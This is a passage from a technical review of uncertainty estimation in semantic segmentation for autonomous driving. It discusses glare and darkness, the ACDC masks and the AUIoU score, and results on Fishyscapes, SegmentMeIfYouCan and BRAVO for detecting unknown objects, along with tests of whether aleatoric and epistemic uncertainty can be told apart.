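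Jagtap and colleagues also compared Hyper-V2X with Monte Carlo dropout. Hyper-V2X had the smaller calibration error, 0.014 against 0.017 for the best dropout setting. They write that it also did better on negative log-likelihood and on the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities, but in their reported results dropout at a rate of 0.1 did better on both. Lower is better for these measures, and dropout had a negative log-likelihood of 0.463 against 0.505 for Hyper-V2X, and a Brier score of 0.142 against 0.162.

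### Saturated and dark pixels

Glare destroys information about things in full view. A camera sensor measures the light reaching each pixel up to a maximum, and an 8-bit image stores the result as a whole number from 0 to 255. Anything brighter than the maximum is also stored as 255. If the white side of a lorry is at twice the maximum brightness and the sky behind it is at four times the maximum, both are stored as 255 and the boundary between them is lost.

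A network can still use the surroundings: a small saturated patch in the middle of a windscreen is almost certainly windscreen. A large patch of glare may have no such clue, and then the network can at best learn how often each class lies behind similar patches. If the hidden class is sky in 70% of cases, vehicle in 20% and road in 10%, the entropy is 0.80. Training on another thousand photographs with the same glare would not reduce the entropy, because different scenes have produced identical pixels.

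The aleatoric map may still show low uncertainty there. Suppose that 98% of the large saturated patches near the horizon in the training images are sky. The best prediction for a patch that hides a white lorry is then 0.98 for sky, with an entropy of only 0.098. The network may be perfectly calibrated over all such patches and still label the lorry as sky with high confidence. Kendall argues in his blog post that high uncertainty might have helped to prevent the May 2016 trailer crash. His account does not establish that the camera was saturated. If it was, the uncertainty would have been high only if bright patches in the training images had often been something other than sky.

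A second, shorter exposure can remove this uncertainty. At a tenth of the exposure time, the lorry has a pixel value of 51 and the sky 102, so the lorry's outline is visible again.

Darkness causes a similar loss at the other end of the scale. Suppose a black coat reflects 4% of the light that falls on it and asphalt reflects 8%. If the sensor responds in proportion to the light and records a white surface as 200 in daylight, it records the coat as 8 and the road as 16. On an unlit street where the same white surface reaches only 5, the values are 0.2 and 0.4, and both round to zero. Real cameras partly compensate with longer exposures and amplification, but these add motion blur and noise.

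### Labelling what the photograph does not show

The ACDC dataset records where bad visibility stops a human observer from telling what an image shows. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) drove around Switzerland in fog, at night, in rain and in snow, then drove the same routes in clear daylight and used GPS to match the frames. The original release has 4,006 images, about a thousand for each condition, labelled with the 19 Cityscapes classes.

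Annotators labelled each image in two stages. In the first, they saw only the bad-weather or night image and left blank any pixel they could not assign to one class with certainty. In the second, they also saw a clear-weather photograph of the same place and the video that the original image came from, and they could fill in blanks and correct mistakes. The clear photograph comes from a different drive, so it can show where a snow-covered pavement runs but not where a pedestrian stood that night. The video can help with moving objects, since someone hidden by darkness in one frame may pass under a street lamp in the next.

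A mask then marks each pixel as valid if its label stayed the same between the stages and invalid if it changed. Training and scoring exclude pixels that remained unclear.

| Pixels | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|
| Valid (same label in both stages) | 84.9% |
| Invalid (label added or changed in the second stage) | 7.5% |
| Still unlabelled | 7.5% |

The extra views thus let annotators label about half of the pixels they had left open when working from the single image. This is direct evidence that much of the doubt came from information missing in the particular photograph, since another view of the same scene could supply it. Extra views could probably resolve more than half, because annotators had only 20 minutes per image in the second stage and were told to label traffic participants and distant or unclear objects first. However, some of the remaining pixels may show objects outside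 the 19 classes, which annotators could not label from any view.

The mask is the closest thing in road-scene research to ground truth for missing information, but it marks what a person could not make out. A network can use brightness differences too faint for the eye to see, and it can fail on pixels that a person would find easy.

The four conditions obscure different parts of a scene. Sakaridis and colleagues trained and tested a separate copy of DeepLabv3+, a widely used segmentation network, on each condition. Road and pavement scored lowest in snow, which covers both surfaces and makes them look alike. The score for people was 53.5% in fog and 78.2% in snow. Sakaridis's group suggests that fog lowers the contrast of distant figures that already span few pixels. At night, scores fell most for poorly lit classes such as buildings, vegetation and sky.

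### A score that rewards doubt in the right places

Sakaridis and colleagues ask a network for two outputs, a class label for every pixel and one confidence value between 0 and 1. They pick a threshold and treat every pixel below it as rejected. For each class, the score at that threshold is

$$\mathrm{UIoU} = \frac{TP + TI}{TP + TI + FP + FN + FI}$$

*TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the usual counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. *TI* counts rejected pixels that the mask marks as invalid, and *FI* counts rejected pixels that it marks as valid. Averaging the uncertainty-aware IoU over thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the AUIoU. A network that is 100% confident everywhere rejects no pixels, so its AUIoU equals its ordinary IoU.

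For example, ten pixels might all be road, eight of them clear and two hidden by darkness. The network labels nine correctly and mislabels one dark pixel as pavement. Its confidence is 0.95 on seven clear pixels, 0.70 on the eighth, 0.60 on the dark pixel it gets right and 0.55 on the one it gets wrong.

| Threshold | Rejected pixels | Score for road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.55 | none | 0.9 |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | one or both dark pixels | 1.0 |
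| 0.70 to 0.95 | both dark pixels and one clear one | 0.9 |
| 0.95 to 1 | all | 0.2 |

The average, weighted by the width of each range, is 0.88. The network ranked the pixels perfectly, with both dark ones at the bottom, but a confidence of 100% everywhere would have scored higher, at 0.9. Low thresholds never reject the dark pixels because their confidence is above one half, and the highest thresholds reject clear road. AUIoU therefore depends on the scale of the confidence values as well as their order.

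This helps explain the results for DeepLabv3+, which Sakaridis and colleagues trained and tested separately on each condition. The last column comes from a network trained and tested on all four together.

| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% everywhere | 68.7% | 59.2% | 73.5% | 70.5% | 70.0% |
| Highest softmax probability | 66.4% | 59.1% | 70.6% | 67.9% | 67.8% |
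| True mask (0 if invalid, 1 if valid) | 73.1% | 67.1% | 75.0% | 72.0% | 73.3% |

The softmax probability scored worse than constant confidence in 13 of the 15 comparisons across three networks. It tied once and scored better once, by half a point at night. Sakaridis's group conclude that softmax is not a good proxy for confidence. The ten-pixel example shows that poorly scaled confidence values could produce the same result, so a ranking score such as AUROC would be needed to tell whether softmax gave the misclassified pixels the lowest confidence.

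Training on the masks directly did not help either. A network with a second output trained to predict the invalid regions scored 52.0%, compared with 53.0% with constant confidence.

The true mask gives a rough idea of the possible gain. For DeepLabv3+, it adds 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog and 1.5 in both rain and snow. The night gain varies by class. Vegetation rises from 76.1% to 92.7%, while people rise only from 67.4% to 70.2% and road from 94.7% to 94.9%. Apparently, much of what annotators could not see at night was foliage, and a smaller share was pedestrians, who matter more to a driver.

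AUIoU accepts only one confidence map, so it cannot test whether an aleatoric map finds the invalid regions better than an epistemic one. It also gives almost no credit for uncertainty caused by something other than missing image information. If a network mislabels a clearly visible tram, rejecting those pixels still counts against the tram class, because the mask marks them as valid. A map that combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty could therefore score lower for correctly assigning high uncertainty to unfamiliar objects.

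### Night is also unfamiliar

A network trained only on daytime images has a further problem at night, because it has never learned what a dark street looks like. HRNet, another segmentation network, scores 80.4% on Cityscapes, but after training on Cityscapes alone it scored 20.6% on ACDC's night images. Training on all four ACDC conditions raised this to 65.3%. The new training images recovered about 45 of the 60 points lost, as we would expect if most of the problem was epistemic.

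The remaining 15 points don't measure missing information alone. ACDC has only 400 night images for training, so more of them might improve the score further, and its test scenes differ from those of Cityscapes. However, even a few images can raise the score a lot. DeepLabv2, an older network, scored 38.0% on the whole ACDC test set after training on Cityscapes, 47.1% after training on 100 ACDC images, 49.3% with 200 and 55.3% with all 1,600.

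The DeepLabv3+ models trained on fog, rain or snow each transferred worst to night, where they scored between 38.0% and 46.0%. The model trained on night images scored between 49.6% and 58.5% on the other three conditions.

Errors on the night sky have both causes. DeepLabv2, trained on daytime images, had an IoU of 2.9% for sky at night, presumably because it had learned that sky is bright. Training on night images taught it what a night sky looks like and raised the IoU to 75.3%. The score rose to 97.0% when Sakaridis and colleagues used the true mask of indiscernible regions as the model's confidence, because the model then got credit for rejecting patches of sky that a person could not identify in the photograph.

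These remedies should affect the two maps differently. Suppose four models classify a pixel from a black coat on an unlit road, and the pixel could show either a person or road surface. The models train first on daytime images only, then also on many night images, and finally with a thermal camera that shows body heat.

| Training and sensors | Probability of person | Average entropy | Mutual information |
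|---|---|---|---|
| Day images only | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.468 | 0.225 |
| Night images added | 0.5 from all four | 0.693 | 0 |
| Thermal camera added | 0.98 from all four | 0.098 | 0 |

If the models are trained only on daytime images, both maps show higher uncertainty at night. Adding night images to the training data removes the disagreement between the models, but the aleatoric map becomes brighter as they learn that the camera cannot distinguish the two. Only the new sensor removes the remaining uncertainty. In his blog post, Kendall expects aleatoric uncertainty to stay constant on unfamiliar data because the problem and the sensor are the same. This reasoning does not apply at night, because the same sensor then delivers less information.

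The day-trained models might instead have agreed, as with the overturned boat. If they had all mistaken the coat for a shadow on the road, for example, both maps would be dark. The ACDC scores cannot show how often this happens, because Sakaridis and colleagues measured accuracy and a single confidence value, not separate aleatoric and epistemic maps.

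## Unfamiliar objects and places

On a dark street, the correct class is still one the network can choose, but a tiger, like the cow in the earlier example, fits none of the 19 scored Cityscapes classes, so any label the network gives it is wrong. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) gave a leading segmentation network a street scene with a tiger in it, and the network labelled the tiger "person" with high confidence.

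The missed CamVid footpath was a different case, because footpaths were a known class that the network had learned badly. Researchers name these cases inconsistently. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) uses "anomaly" only for an unusual example of a known class. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses it for objects that fit no class, so a car in a new colour does not count. The tests below mostly concern objects that fit no class.

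### Why softmax can be confident about a tiger

The softmax uses only the differences between logits and discards their absolute size. A pedestrian might produce a logit of 12 for person and 7 each for road and car, while a tiger produces 3 for person and −2 for each of the others. Both get a probability of 0.99 for person, because the tiger is a poor match for what the network has learned about people but an even worse match for the other classes. The highest logit would distinguish the two, since it is 12 for the pedestrian and only 3 for the tiger.

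Shoeb's group tested whether the discarded information helps, using a network built on DINOv2, a large vision model trained on unlabelled images. Their main score was average precision, which is the share of flagged pixels that belong to unknown objects, averaged over thresholds that catch more and more of those objects. A perfect map scores 100%, and a random one scores the share of unknown-object pixels in the data, often below 1%. On LostAndFound, a set of road-hazard photographs taken with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, the highest logit scored 60.2% and softmax entropy 36.9%. On a more varied set of obstacle photographs, both measures scored 42.7%.

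Unusually strong features can also raise confidence. The final layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel's features plus a constant, so doubling every feature doubles the logit, apart from the constant. Doubling logits of 4, 2 and 0 raises the top class's probability from 0.87 to 0.98, even if no training pixel had features that strong. In 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, give high-confidence predictions far from their training data.

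Ordinary training does not correct this. Cityscapes images contain things outside the 19 classes, but training skips those pixels, so the loss does not penalize confident predictions there.

### Three ways an ensemble can respond

Since the training images do not determine how a network should classify a tiger, separately trained models may classify it differently. But they won't always disagree, as this example with four models and two classes shows.

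| Response to the tiger | Probability of person | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident disagreement | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| Shared mistake | 0.9 from all four | 0.325 | 0 |
| Shared doubt | 0.5 from all four | 0.693 | 0 |

The tiger is bright on the epistemic map only if the networks confidently disagree about it. They are likely to make the same mistake, as with the overturned boat, if the tiger resembles the pedestrians in the training images in some way, such as having legs or being on the pavement. Feature collapse would also hide the tiger from a density estimate. Disagreement can shrink further as networks grow, which researchers call epistemic collapse.

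In outlier exposure, engineers paste objects from other photograph collections into road scenes and train the network to give those pixels high entropy or low logits, so that it marks unfamiliar objects as uncertain. In the DINOv2 test by Shoeb and colleagues, this raised the average precision of softmax entropy from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound and from 42.7% to 81.5% on a more varied set of photographs. It also lowered mIoU on Cityscapes by about two points.

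Shoeb and colleagues argue that outlier exposure turns epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty. After such training, a tiger could be bright on the map of average entropy and dark on the map of mutual information, the reverse of the usual pattern. They also ask whether an object still counts as out-of-distribution once the network has trained on others like it.

### Fishyscapes: pasted objects and a hidden test

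Blum's group built Fishyscapes in 2019 to test whether uncertainty maps detect unknown objects. They pasted objects without a Cityscapes class, such as animals, boats and sofas, into 1,000 Cityscapes images, and added synthetic fog to some so that nobody could find the objects by comparing each image with the original. A second set uses 275 real LostAndFound images with new pixel labels. For a third set, a program collects new objects from the web every three months. Researchers submit their code and never see the test images, so they can't train a detector for those objects.

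Disagreement between dropout passes did better here than a single softmax.

| Measure | Average precision, pasted objects | Average precision, real objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| Softmax entropy | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Mutual information from dropout | 48.7% | 9.8% |

Mutual information roughly tripled the score in both sets, as we would expect if passes often disagree about unknown objects. But retraining the network with dropout cut its mIoU on Cityscapes from 80.3% to 73.8%. The score on real objects was still low, and catching 95% of their pixels meant wrongly flagging 38.5% of the rest. Blum and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough for safety-critical use.

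Results on the web images also showed a weakness in testing with pasted objects. Between March and June 2019, Blum's group improved the blending by adding motion blur and matching colours more closely. The average precision of their best density method fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while mutual information rose from 52.1% to 54.7%. The density method had probably been responding partly to traces of the pasting.

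### SegmentMeIfYouCan: counting objects instead of pixels

Chan's group used only real photographs. Their anomaly track has 100 images from around the world, with 26 kinds of unknown object, such as animals and unusual vehicles. Their obstacle track has 327 images of the road ahead, some taken at night or on snow, with 31 kinds of obstacle, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Scores on the obstacle track cover only the road area.

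In pixel scores, one large object can outweigh many small ones. If a cow covers 9,900 pixels and a lost box covers 100, a map that detects only the cow finds 99% of the obstacle pixels but only half of the objects. Chan's group therefore also score connected regions, comparing each true region with all the predicted regions that touch it. They use an adjusted IoU that does not penalise a prediction for also covering a neighbouring obstacle, and count a true region as found if this overlap exceeds a threshold.

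On the obstacle track, the two methods based on disagreement did worse than a plain softmax. The third column below gives the FPR@95, which here is the share of clear road wrongly flagged. The last two columns count regions, with a required overlap of 0.25.

| Method | Average precision | Clear road flagged | Obstacles found (of 388) | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 15.7% | 16.6% | 133 | 1,494 |
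| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.7% | 50.6% | 37 | 2,782 |
| Ensemble | 1.1% | 77.2% | 53 | 3,758 |
| Maximised entropy (outlier exposure) | 85.1% | 0.8% | 252 | 151 |

Obstacles cover 0.12% of the image area and clear road covers 39%, so fewer than 4 in every 1,000 pixels flagged at the ensemble's 95% threshold belonged to an obstacle. Shoeb's group attributes the low ranking of uncertainty methods to overconfidence on unseen classes. Such overconfidence explains missed obstacles, but does not by itself explain thousands of falsely flagged regions on clear road.

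### An unfamiliar object or an unfamiliar place

Unfamiliar surroundings could explain the false regions. A dog on a familiar street should appear on the epistemic map as a bright, roughly dog-shaped patch. On a snow-covered industrial estate, the ground, the buildings and the light may all differ from the training images, so the whole map can brighten.

Suppose mutual information is 0.02 on a familiar road and 0.35 on a dog standing on it, but 0.40 on an unfamiliar snowy road and 0.50 on a dog standing there. A threshold of 0.2 isolates the dog on the familiar road but flags the entire snowy scene. Raising the threshold to 0.45 isolates the dog in the snow but misses the dog on the familiar road. No single threshold isolates both dogs, even though each has higher mutual information than its surroundings.

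Results from Chan's group support this explanation for some methods. The obstacle track includes varied road surfaces, darkness and snow, so it resembles Cityscapes much less than LostAndFound does. The table compares FPR@95 on the two sets.

| Method | LostAndFound | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.0% | 50.6% |
| Feature density | 10.4% | 46.4% |
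| Ensemble | 82.0% | 77.2% |

Softmax did better on the less familiar roads, while dropout and feature density did worse. The obstacles also differ between the two sets, so the surroundings may not explain the whole change. Unfamiliar surroundings cannot be the ensemble's main problem, because it flagged an even larger share of the clear pixels on roads like those in Cityscapes.

High uncertainty in an unfamiliar place can be justified. Blum's group found many false positives in scenes that looked different from Cityscapes, and the network's class labels were also often wrong there. A test for unknown objects counts every flagged pixel outside those objects as a false positive, even if high uncertainty about its class label was justified.

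The study cites a proposal by Malinin and Gales to treat unfamiliar input as a third kind of uncertainty, called distributional, and tests a network designed to estimate it. In the example images, the network distinguished unknown objects from merely unfamiliar surroundings. Its average precision on real objects was 34.3%, the best in the study, compared with 9.8% for mutual information. However, to detect 95% of those objects' pixels, the network also had to flag 47.4% of the other pixels, compared with 38.5% for mutual information.

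Part of a scene can also be less familiar than the rest. In example images from Pavlitska and colleagues, a mixture-of-experts model with city and motorway experts showed uncertainty along object outlines, as other methods did, but also near the edge of the motorway. They interpret the uncertainty near the motorway's edge as epistemic.

### The BRAVO challenge

The 2024 BRAVO challenge tested networks on both known classes in bad conditions and unknown objects. In the main track, researchers could use only Cityscapes as labelled road data for training, and their networks had to output a class and one confidence value for each pixel. The challenge had six test sets (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024, *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*). Two contain real images, one from ACDC, showing fog, night, rain and snow, and the other from SegmentMeIfYouCan. The other four contain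 altered Cityscapes images, with raindrops on the lens, light flares, unknown objects or replaced backgrounds.

A semantic score measures accuracy on known classes and how well confidence matches it. It combines mIoU, calibration error and four measures of whether correct pixels get higher confidence than wrong ones. An out-of-distribution score measures whether unknown objects get low confidence. The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of these two scores *S* and *O*:

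$$\mathrm{BRAVO} = \frac{2SO}{S+O}$$

The BRAVO index is the harmonic mean of a semantic score and an out-of-distribution score, so it penalises a model that does well on only one. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) describes the winning entry, which added a single linear layer to DINOv2 to convert its features into logits. The entry's semantic score of 69.8 and out-of-distribution score of 88.1 gave an index of 77.9, compared with 47.1 for the best baseline. The organisers list 61.2 as the best index from any other team, while Kerssies and colleagues also count an entry that scored 67.8.

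Across the submissions, the semantic and out-of-distribution scores were uncorrelated (*R* = −0.05). Two of the winning team's models show how far the two scores can diverge. Both use the largest DINOv2, but one replaces the linear layer with Mask2Former, a more elaborate decoder that predicts whole regions and then classifies each. The ensemble in the table came from another team.

| Model | mIoU | Wrong pixels accepted | Out-of-distribution score |
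|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble C | 73.9% | 34.7% | 58.2 |
| DINOv2 with linear decoder | 77.6% | 37.6% | 83.4 |
| DINOv2 with Mask2Former decoder | 78.2% | 63.6% | 92.1 |

The third column gives the FPR@95 with correctly labelled pixels as the positives. For Mask2Former, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of those pixels also accepted 63.6% of the wrongly labelled ones. In the test for unknown objects, the positives are the unknown pixels. A threshold that flagged 95% of them also flagged 4.5% of the other pixels with Mask2Former and 15.3% with the linear decoder. Mask2Former was therefore the best of the team's models at detecting unknown objects but the worst at detecting its own errors on known classes.

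Its confidence formula suggests why it did well on unknown objects. For each class *c*, the program adds up the contributions of all *N* predicted regions:

$$P_c = \sum_{n=1}^{N} m_n\,p_n(c)$$

Here $m_n$ is the degree to which the pixel belongs to region *n*, and $p_n(c)$ is the probability that the region shows class *c*. Unlike softmax probabilities, these totals need not add up to 1. If a tiger pixel belongs to the "person" region to a degree of 0.1 and to no other region, its highest confidence is at most 0.1. But a bus that the network mistakes for a truck can lie fully inside a region with a truck probability of 0.95, so its pixels get high confidence. Such confident mistakes are one possible reason for the poor error detection, which Kerssies's group leave for future work.

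In a second track, researchers could also train on other road datasets, but its best index was only 62.6. Vu's group found this surprising because more varied training data should reduce epistemic uncertainty. The leading teams used different models in the two tracks, so the result does not show that the extra data was useless.

The flare images come closest to a test of glare. The BRAVO organisers added synthetic flares to 308 Cityscapes images but excluded pixels hidden by the brightest parts. The score therefore measures how well a network performs around a flare, not whether its confidence drops where the flare has destroyed the image. The organisers call both the excluded pixels and those covered by unknown objects "invalid", although a person can clearly see an unknown object such as a sheep on the road.

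### What pretraining changed

Kerssies's group also compared DINOv2 with DeiT III, a network of the same size pretrained on ImageNet, a smaller collection of labelled photographs. Both had a linear decoder and learned the road classes from Cityscapes. The figures are each model's combined score on each BRAVO test set.

| Test set | DeiT III | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real unknown objects | 50.1 | 83.1 |
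| Unknown objects added to Cityscapes | 58.5 | 68.6 |
| Fog, night, rain and snow | 58.8 | 66.9 |
| Raindrops on the lens | 65.6 | 72.9 |
| Replaced backgrounds | 65.1 | 70.2 |
| Light flares | 71.4 | 70.6 |

Pretraining helped most with real unknown objects and did not improve the flare score. The flare result may understate the benefit, because the combined score includes a measure of error detection that tends to favour models that make more errors. The pattern is still plausible, since broad pretraining can teach a network what a sheep looks like but cannot recover the parts of an image hidden by flare.

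A vast collection of photographs used to pretrain a network probably includes many of the "unknown" objects, which are unknown only because the road labels have no class for them. A network pretrained this way is less likely to give a sheep the features of a pedestrian, so its features can distinguish the two even without a sheep class.

More recent results are consistent with this. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) measured the density of features from different pretrained networks and averaged the results over three sets of road images. With the same network design, pretraining on ImageNet labels gave an average precision of 51.9%, while DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, gave 68.7%. The transformer version of DINOv3 reached 77.5%, compared with 74.3% for the transformer version of DINOv2.

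The largest change may be in unfamiliar places. Delić and colleagues also tested several detectors on ISSU, a road benchmark with its own training set. They trained each detector on either ISSU or Cityscapes, then used it to detect obstacles in the same ISSU images. The table gives the FPR@95 for the benchmark's "static" images.

| Detector | Trained on ISSU | Trained on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
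| UNO | 1.2% | 90.8% |
| EAM | 1.6% | 93.4% |
| RbA | 1.7% | 68.9% |
| PixOOD (DINOv2 features) | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| SAFe (DINOv3 features) | 1.5% | 1.7% |

UNO, EAM and RbA, which all use Mask2Former and outlier exposure, flagged most of the clear pixels on unfamiliar roads. Results for the two detectors that rely on DINO features barely changed. However, UNO flagged 92.3% of clear pixels in the benchmark's "temporal" images even after training on ISSU, so unfamiliar roads are not its only problem. SAFe had a lower average precision than UNO on static images (32.1% versus 55.5%) when both were trained on Cityscapes and tested on the whole scene instead of just the road.

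### The best results of 2025 and 2026

On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, the best average precision in 2021 was 85.1%. RbA reached 95.1% in 2023, and Delić's group report 95.5% for SAFe in 2026. When set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, SAFe also flags 0.04% of the clear road, so about 88% of the pixels it flags belong to an obstacle. On the anomaly track, SAFe scored 95.9%, slightly below the 96.3% that UNO scored in 2024. In 2025, Shoeb's group had already described the available benchmarks as saturated.

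Fishyscapes scores have risen too. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an average precision of 95.3% on pasted objects and 93.1% on real ones. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because a plain softmax scores 40.3% on real objects in the 2025 paper, compared with 1.8% in the original study. The underlying network or the choice of images must differ.

Other recent methods combine vision with language. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and needs no retraining. It reaches 75.0% on real Fishyscapes objects with text prompts for unknown objects. Someone has to anticipate what those objects might be to write the prompts. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) also reports gains from adding language. In its comparison on SegmentMeIfYouCan,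 softmax confidence is far behind, with region scores below 15 out of 100.

SAFe, the strongest detector, is far too slow for a moving car, taking 7.7 seconds to process a Cityscapes-size image. Three quarters of that time goes to SAM 3, a general-purpose segmentation model that outlines objects so that SAFe can average its scores over each one. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) aims for a faster version of the PixOOD detector.

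### Which objects detectors still miss

Small objects remain difficult, which high pixel scores can hide. RbA had an average precision of 95.1% on the obstacle track but a region score of only 57.4 out of 100, and the best region score in the survey by Shoeb's group was 78.4. OoDIS, a benchmark that requires a separate outline for every object, is even harder. SAFe leads on OoDIS in the comparison by Delić's group, with only 41.7% on road obstacles and 32.6% on LostAndFound images.

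One cause is the resolution of the pretrained models. A typical vision transformer divides the image into patches 16 pixels wide and gives each patch one set of features. An object ten pixels across fills at most 39% of a patch, so the features can mostly reflect the road around it. When Kerssies's group halved the patch width, average precision for unknown objects rose from 76.7% to 81.7%, but the model needed more computation.

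Segment-based methods can also miss an object completely. The detector LR gets its regions from an earlier version of SAM, which outlines only what a prompt indicates. LR had the highest region score on LostAndFound, 72.6, but it had to flag every pixel to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. Apparently, more than 5% of the obstacle pixels had received the lowest possible score, as would happen if SAM never outlined the objects.

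SAFe runs a similar risk when it cleans up its map. It uses SAM 3 to find road, pavement, terrain, vegetation and sky, and sets the anomaly score there to the minimum. On real Fishyscapes objects, averaging over segments and suppressing these areas raised average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%, but also raised the share of normal pixels flagged from 2.5% to 11.0% at the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels. SAM 3 may have included a few small objects in the road, so the clean-up suppressed pixels the detector needed to find.

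The benchmarks leave out some difficult cases. SegmentMeIfYouCan's standard procedure discards predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track and 500 on the anomaly track, which can remove a correct detection of a distant object. It also uses the true labels to set the threshold for region scores, and a car on the road does not have those labels. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) criticises existing tests for their limited range of weather, scenes and objects, and proposes a new benchmark to cover more of them. Shoeb's group point out that safety rules keep researchers from recording complex scenes, so this research does not yet cover moving or partly hidden unknown objects, such as a deer stepping out from behind a parked van.

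## Whether the two maps really separate the causes

A map can be good at detecting unknown objects without separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because it may show equally high uncertainty wherever annotators disagree. Researchers therefore test both maps on two tasks, matching annotator disagreement and detecting unfamiliar images. If the split works, the aleatoric map should be better at matching disagreement and the epistemic map better at detecting unfamiliar images, while total uncertainty should predict errors best.

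Researchers call the two estimates entangled when they rise and fall together instead of tracking separate causes. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet, where each photograph has one label, and found that none gave a disentangled pair of estimates. In a road image, the two kinds of uncertainty can occur in different places, which might make them easier to separate.

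### Street scenes with ambiguous labels

*ValUES* tested this directly on street scenes. It trained HRNet on images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and used Cityscapes photographs, which have the same 19 classes, as the unfamiliar images.

These images have only one annotation each, so the researchers had to create the disagreement. They added an artificial second class, such as "road 2", for each of road, pavement, person, car and vegetation, and switched the label to it with a probability of one third. Nothing in the image shows whether a label was switched, so the best prediction for a road pixel is 2/3 road and 1/3 road 2, which has an entropy of 0.637. More images labelled this way would not reduce that entropy.

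In the table below, the match with switched labels is a correlation across the pixels of the game images, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The AUROC measures how well uncertainty, summed over all pixels in an image, separates Cityscapes photographs from game images.

| Method | Match with switched labels: aleatoric map | Match with switched labels: epistemic map | AUROC, unfamiliar images: aleatoric map | AUROC, unfamiliar images: epistemic map |
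|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.28 | −0.23 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.26 | −0.16 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Stochastic segmentation network | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.86 |

The last row swaps the two formulas. A stochastic segmentation network draws different plausible labellings of one image, so the researchers used the differences between its samples (mutual information) to measure aleatoric uncertainty and the average entropy to measure epistemic uncertainty.

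For every method, the aleatoric map matched the switched labels better than the epistemic map did. For three of the four methods, the epistemic map was clearly better at identifying Cityscapes photographs. The exception was Monte Carlo dropout, whose epistemic map did barely better than chance. The researchers placed dropout only at the end of each branch of HRNet, so a different placement might have worked better.

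The correlation of 0.27 for the map that is supposed to show aleatoric uncertainty may be low partly because of the reference. The label switches cover whole areas, so the reference shows no extra uncertainty at outlines. Where road meets pavement, uncertainty about both the edge and the switch can raise a network's entropy to 1.33, about twice that of the road's interior. The resulting bright outlines lower the correlation even if the uncertainty about the edge is justified. The stochastic segmentation network largely avoids this problem, because whole areas change class together from one sample to the next while uncertainty about edges remains within each sample. However, it was less accurate, with an overlap score of 65.5% against 71.9% for the ensemble.

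The result also depends on how researchers reduce a map to one number per image. When they used the most uncertain patch of 10 by 10 pixels instead of the sum, the AUROC of the ensemble's epistemic map hardly changed, at 0.91. The AUROC of its aleatoric map fell from 0.67 to 0.29, so the game images usually contained the more uncertain patch. An aleatoric map that scores above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of entanglement. The photographs might also be more ambiguous than the game images, and a perfect aleatoric map should show that difference.

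Two earlier studies claimed that test-time augmentation captures aleatoric uncertainty, while a third claimed that it captures epistemic uncertainty. Training teaches a network to give the same labels to an image and its mirror image, so differing predictions suggest that the image is unlike the training data. The AUROC of 0.94 supports the epistemic interpretation. The method needed only four passes per image.

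### When the separation helps

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is most useful when some familiar images are ambiguous. *ValUES* showed this with artificial images of spheres. The unfamiliar images contained new shapes, shades or positions, and the table gives the ensemble's AUROC for detecting them.

| Measure | All images clear | Some familiar images blurred |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | 0.95 | 0.50 |
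| Average entropy | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Mutual information | 0.95 | 0.85 |

If every image is clear, any of the measures can detect the unfamiliar ones, because only those cause uncertainty. If some familiar images have blurred edges and disputed outlines, total entropy is no better than guessing, while mutual information still detects most unfamiliar images. Road scenes are closer to the second case, since almost every street has kerbs and distant objects.

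For finding errors on street scenes, total uncertainty had no clear advantage over the aleatoric part. The researchers discarded the game images one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the average error of those that remained. The ensemble scored 24.02 with total entropy, 24.05 with average entropy and 25.68 with mutual information (lower is better). A single network using its highest softmax probability scored 24.20. The ensemble's calibration error was about 15.6% with either total or average entropy.

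The maps were harder to distinguish on lung scans, where four radiologists had outlined each nodule. In one of the two tests on familiar scans, the ensemble's average entropy correlated with the radiologists' disagreement at 0.49, and mutual information at 0.39. The researchers concluded that separation works on artificial data but may not carry over to real data. They want anyone proposing a new method to show that it separates the uncertainties and that the separation helps with a task.

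### Are switched labels a fair test?

Christensen and colleagues summarise the *ValUES* results more negatively, as showing that the theoretically right measure often does not perform best. They also call the label switching a poor simulation of aleatoric uncertainty, because a simple hand-coded addition to the network could capture it perfectly.

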